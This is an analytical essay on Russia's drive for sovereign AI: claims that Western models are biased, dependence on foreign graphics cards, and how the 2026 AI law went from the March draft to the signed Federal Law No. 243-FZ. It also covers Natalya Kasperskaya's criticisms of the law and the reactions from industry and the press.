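The main objection to using Russian models and data is that this would replace a foreign slant with one chosen in Russia. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* argues that Russia wants a closed system in which models work under total state supervision and reproduce only acceptable narratives. The center is a campaign group in a country at war with Russia, and "total" overstates the evidence, because GigaChat preferred American accounts of history and its predecessor RuGPT-3 contradicted Moscow about the airliner. However, the refusals give the group's fear some support, since they are most frequent in Russian and on questions about Russia's leaders.

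Defenders of national models can reply that every model has some slant, and that a country may reasonably prefer one subject to its own laws. A Russian who objects to an answer from ChatGPT can't vote for the officials who regulate OpenAI. Russia is also not the only country that wants its own models. Bylieva and Nordmann list India, France, Germany and Saudi Arabia among the countries that have announced national AI, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing in 2024 that leadership in AI is also about "exporting the values that the technology upholds". Noels and colleagues, who documented the Russian refusals, suggest that investment in domestic systems could help, because users are better off with models from different regions and with different outlooks.

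That reply is stronger for Germany or India than for Russia. The law can hold a model to account for its slant only if people can challenge it, in court or in the press, without getting into trouble, and in Russia the law is one of the reasons a chatbot would avoid the subject of the war. The benefit of variety also depends on keeping foreign models available. Putin's choice window would preserve that benefit, but a ban would leave Russians with fewer points of view than they have now and no easy way to find out what the domestic model had left out.

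### Chips

Russian models and Russian data would not remove the dependence on foreign graphics cards, which worried Kasperskaya most in November 2026. Nvidia stopped selling in Russia after the invasion of February 2022 (The Moscow Times, 2023), and its cards now arrive through intermediaries. Vesti's headline quoted her as saying that the United States can control every graphics card, but in the text she said only that the West could begin to do so.

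If deliveries stopped, cards already in Russia would go on working, and so would models already trained, including any downloaded foreign model with open weights. The loss would come later, when cards wore out and developers needed more to train the next generation of models. Controlling each card would take more effort than stopping deliveries, because grey imports pass through resellers the maker may not know. The American government would have to track every card through those resellers or require Nvidia to build in a way to locate it.

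Vesti cites a forecast that the Russian AI market will need 70,000 cards by 2030. That is modest by world standards, since Elon Musk's xAI put more than that into a single data centre in 2024. Even so, Putin warned at AI Journey that shortages of components and electricity were holding the industry back, and that investors in AI might not recover their money.

The shortage of chips also indirectly affects the output of Russian models. Training a model from scratch on carefully chosen Russian texts takes far more chips than retraining weights that Alibaba gives away, so the shortage makes foreign weights more attractive. Kasperskaya advised looking to China for hardware. A Russian company that did so could end up running a model built from Chinese weights on Chinese chips, replacing much of its dependence on one foreign country with dependence on another.

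## The Russian AI law of 2026 and the responses to it

Many Russian officials share the view that Western models are biased against Russia. At the AI Journey conference in November 2023, three years before his speech there about alien values, Vladimir Putin called Western search engines and generative models selective and biased, and complained that they ignored or even "cancelled" Russian culture. GZERO Media reported that he also warned against a Western monopoly on AI and promised a strategy to fund supercomputers and education. At the same conference in 2025, according to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoRank, he said that language models had become vital tools for shaping public opinion, so dependence on foreign ones threatened Russia's values as well as its technology. Valery Fadeyev, who heads the president's Human Rights Council, apparently tested ChatGPT in March 2025, but no news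 agency report of the test has turned up, and his questions and its answers are unknown.

There is no evidence that officials got this idea from Kasperskaya, and its history makes that unlikely. In Small Wars Journal, the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva traces it to the Moscow protests of December 2011, when young people organised through social media against election fraud. She argues that Putin concluded from them that Western values had become a means of destabilising his government. Russia's military doctrine of 2014, adopted eight years before ChatGPT appeared, listed among the threats to the country any information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", particularly among the young. Kasperskaya and the officials could easily have reached the same view of chatbots separately, because they already held that view of the internet.

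### From the March draft to the June bill

On 18 March 2026 the Digital Ministry published a bill on the "fundamentals of state regulation" of AI and invited comments until 15 April. The law firm KKMP's summary, *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), lists traditional values among the bill's seven principles. The phrase refers to a list that Putin approved by decree in November 2022, which includes patriotism, service to the fatherland, the strong family and historical memory, but also human rights, mercy and justice. Most of these values are so general that few of ChatGPT's answers would contradict them outright.

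Two provisions came close to the remedy attributed to Kasperskaya. One would have required developers who wanted "sovereign" or "national" status for a model to build and train it in Russia, on Russian data and under the direction of Russian citizens. The other would have let the government act against foreign systems. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a ban on cross-border AI solutions among the provisions later removed. That term would presumably have covered services like ChatGPT, which run on servers abroad.

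Businesses objected that costs would rise, product launches would slow and developers would move to other countries, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). They also pointed out that no Russian model met all the conditions, since every developer used foreign components and open datasets. Denis Baranov, the head of Positive Technologies, feared that restrictions would slow the development of business. His company works in cybersecurity, as Kasperskaya's does, so their industry was not united behind strict rules.

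The government retreated in stages. By late May it had dropped the rule on training data, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early June Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told the St Petersburg economic forum that the government was not considering any bans, "including on foreign neural networks". Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026), citing TASS, adds that he expected state bodies and critical infrastructure to use Russian products but would leave private companies free to choose.

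The version that reporters saw later that month had 13 articles instead of 21 and a new name, "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies". According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), it applied only to large models with more than a billion parameters (weights). The government had also removed the category of "trusted" models, which it had planned for systems approved for state bodies and critical infrastructure. According to Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026), the government would decide which sensitive areas had to use Russian models. Foreign systems already in use there could stay until 2032 if all their data remained in Russia.

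Varfolomeeva had written in May that the restrictions on foreign models were a logical extension of Russia's military doctrine on values. The government dropped the restrictions a month later. The doctrine may explain why officials wanted the power to restrict foreign models, but they apparently gave more weight to objections from businesses when deciding whether to keep it.

### What the law requires

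The bill reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*. Deputies passed it in its second and third readings on 8 July, as RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) reported. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. The general provisions take effect on 1 September 2026 and the duties of developers of sovereign and national models on 1 March 2027, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

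According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a model counts as sovereign or national only if its developer is a Russian company in which the Russian state, or a Russian citizen without a second nationality, controls more than half of the votes. The developer must also process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country, and obtain confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and traditional values.

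For sovereign status, the Russian developer must also carry out every stage of the work and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training. For national status, the developer must determine the model's essential characteristics but can use components that others have released under an open-source licence. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) explains more simply that a national model may contain open foreign components, while a sovereign one may contain only Russian components. According to a source of the business outlet RBC, cited by Meduza, Sberbank's model qualifies as sovereign and Yandex's as national, which fits Yandex's use of Alibaba's weights.

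Neither definition, as Pepeliaev Group describes them, includes a rule about where the training texts come from. Sberbank could train a sovereign model largely on American websites, and the law makes this easier by letting developers of sovereign and national models use any freely accessible work without the copyright holder's consent. The law does not include the demand for Russian data, which is half of the remedy attributed to Kasperskaya.

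The values check remains, but the government still has to write the procedure for it. A post on the forum Linux.org.ru (2026) noted how unusual it was to ask whether a set of numbers complies with spiritual and moral values. The check would also be hard to carry out, because inspectors would have to judge a model mainly by its answers, which the operator can change with a filter or a sentence of instructions. *Punished for a Prompt*, published by the independent science outlet T-invariant, describes two ways to make a model conform. A developer can remove forbidden subjects from the training data, but the model may then fill the gap with plausible inventions. Developers therefore usually rely on fine-tuning, which can leave the unwanted facts in the weights. If Kasperskaya is right that a model's only values are the filters people add, the inspectors will be certifying only those filters.

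The law also lets the government decide where people may use only sovereign or national models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example. The long transition weakens this power. A ministry that has Alibaba's Qwen running on its own servers by 1 March 2027 could keep using it until 1 September 2032, but a ministry whose staff use ChatGPT could not keep using that, because their data goes abroad.

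These rules address data leaks and, in part, the state's dependence on foreign suppliers, but they do little about information influence on the public. The law does not require private users to switch to a Russian model, so a student who asks ChatGPT about the Maidan will get the same answer as before.

### Kasperskaya's objections

Kasperskaya attacked the bill from the day it reached the Duma, even though it promotes Russian models. On 25 June she complained that "regulation" had been dropped from the title and that the definition of AI was broad enough to include Microsoft Excel, according to Nakanune.ru's *Под определение ИИ в законопроекте подходит Microsoft Excel* (2026). Her remark about Excel has some basis, because the law defines AI partly by results that match or exceed those of human thought, and a spreadsheet can do arithmetic better than a person. But the broad definition has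 little practical effect, since the law's duties apply only to models that have learned from data and have at least a billion parameters, which excludes Excel.

She published her fullest criticism on Telegram, and ComNews' *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026) reported it on 3 July. She saw no reason to support the use of AI when people can "simply use" it. She also described a rival bill that she had helped to write as a member of an upper-house working group, which Senator Vladimir Kozhin set up in 2025 to limit risky uses of generative AI. By her account, the group presented the bill to Putin on 9 December 2025 and he supported it, but the Digital Ministry then spent six months turning it into something else.

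The rival bill, as she describes it, let developers build whatever they liked but restricted others' use of the results in areas that directly affect people's lives, such as education, public administration and the drafting of laws. The regulator FSTEC, the security service FSB and a consortium of research institutes and AI companies would have inspected a model before it received "trusted" status. Under the ministry's bill, she wrote, people could use AI in place of textbooks or to write laws.

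Her main complaint was that the ministry had replaced "trusted" with "sovereign", a label that she said depended essentially on whether the model was made in Russia. That is a little unfair to the final text, which also sets conditions on ownership, reproducibility and values. It also requires developers of sovereign and national models to take security measures and keep documents that let others assess the model's safety. But she is right about the main point. A model can meet every condition on ownership and location and still leak documents or invent court rulings, and the definitions do not require an outside security inspection like the one in the rival bill. Such inspections would probably also benefit her own industry by bringing work to security companies.

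On 8 July, the day of the final vote, BFM.ru reported her argument that the law was originally meant to curb the risks of AI and now only prescribed its use. "Prescribed" is a strong word for a law that leaves private companies free to choose, but one of the law's stated aims is faster adoption of large models in public administration. Three days later, BFM.ru quoted her as saying that a week from introduction to adoption was unprecedented for the IT industry and that the law ignored experts' opinions.

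Going by the dates, the bill took 13 days from introduction to adoption, which is still very fast for the country's first law on AI. Her claim about experts is only half right. Businesses commented on the March draft and got much of what they asked for, and the president's council on civil legislation also criticised that draft. The experts the ministry ignored were those who, like her, wanted more limits. She says nobody held public hearings on the June bill, which differed so much from the March draft that comments on the draft could hardly replace comments on the bill.

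In July Kasperskaya objected to giving schoolchildren and officials any insufficiently tested model, including GigaChat. Her objections did not concern foreign values, and she did not complain that Russians would still be able to use ChatGPT or that a sovereign model could learn from Western texts. Her position is consistent with what she told the students in Novosibirsk about leaving decisions to people, and with her worries about leaks and fraud.

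Kasperskaya's position is also consistent with a fear of foreign influence. Limits on AI in schools would keep ChatGPT out of history lessons, and OpenAI is unlikely to give the FSB its model weights to inspect, so ChatGPT would probably not become "trusted". But a Russian company could submit a downloaded copy of Qwen, and her scheme, as ComNews describes it, would not exclude the model for being Chinese if inspectors found it secure. The officials who drafted the law emphasized national origin and traditional values more than she did.

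### Responses from industry and the press

Kasperskaya also charged that the bill served only Sberbank and Yandex. Artem Karpov, operations director of ArchiTech AI, told ComNews that he would not say anyone had written it for particular firms. But he thought that rules built around national foundation models would strengthen the largest companies, which already have the infrastructure, computing power and data. He added that the Russian market also includes firms that make applications and help others use several providers safely. RBC's source also supports the charge, naming Sberbank and Yandex as the companies that qualify.

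Other critics shared the worry, telling BFM.ru in a report of 5 July that the bill did not protect citizens' rights, left key terms unexplained and could entrench the biggest companies. Market participants cited in the same report admitted that some provisions were questionable but preferred the new version to the old one. Their preference is understandable, because the March draft could have shut down products that run on foreign models, while the worst risk to a small developer under the new bill was losing state contracts to Sberbank.

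Yelena Butaeva, a legal scholar at the Baltic Federal University, thought, like Kasperskaya, that the law had lost something important. Writing in Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), she regretted that the shortened law no longer mentions users, and said it should define the rights and duties of owners, developers and users. But she thought deputies had probably hurried because the professional community asked them to, so as not to hold up the technology. In September, RBC's *Свобода или регулирование* (2026) reported that the law did not yet restrict developers, though experts saw possible barriers.

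Some of the missing rules may return. By October the Digital Ministry was preparing six decrees to fill in the law's details, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Закон для нейросети* (2026). A group of experts had separately published a draft law on the safe use of AI that would add duties for producers and operators, protect users and set out who is liable for a model's mistakes. These provisions are closer to the risks Kasperskaya wanted the first law to address, although nothing connects her with the draft.

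Foreign critics doubted that there was much for the law to support. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) called the law an inadvertent admission that Russia has almost no sovereign AI, since almost all of its major models are based on foreign ones. GigaChat seems to be an exception, but the lawmakers did create a second category for models with foreign components.

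Russian outlets mostly repeated Kasperskaya's claims without checking them. On 2 July, Nakanune.ru ran a headline with her claim that the government had rushed in the bill "in the interests of business". BFM.ru ran three stories featuring her in a week, the first of which also included other opinions. ComNews did the most to get a response. It put questions to the Digital Ministry, which did not answer, and reported the views of Karpov, who partly disagreed with her.

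Nearly all of this coverage concerned the law or the market. No direct reply to her warnings about foreign models has turned up from OpenAI, Russian developers or officials, who may have seen nothing in them to dispute. The closest to a reply was *ИИ не запретить* (2026) ("AI can't be banned") by the economist Vasily Koltashov, which doesn't mention her. He argued that Russian businesses will go on using American and Chinese systems through VPNs, intermediaries and offices in China, because Russian AI cannot do everything they need. He wanted a strict ban only where state secrets are involved, and doubted that officials would obey even that, since government offices were still using Windows years into the war.
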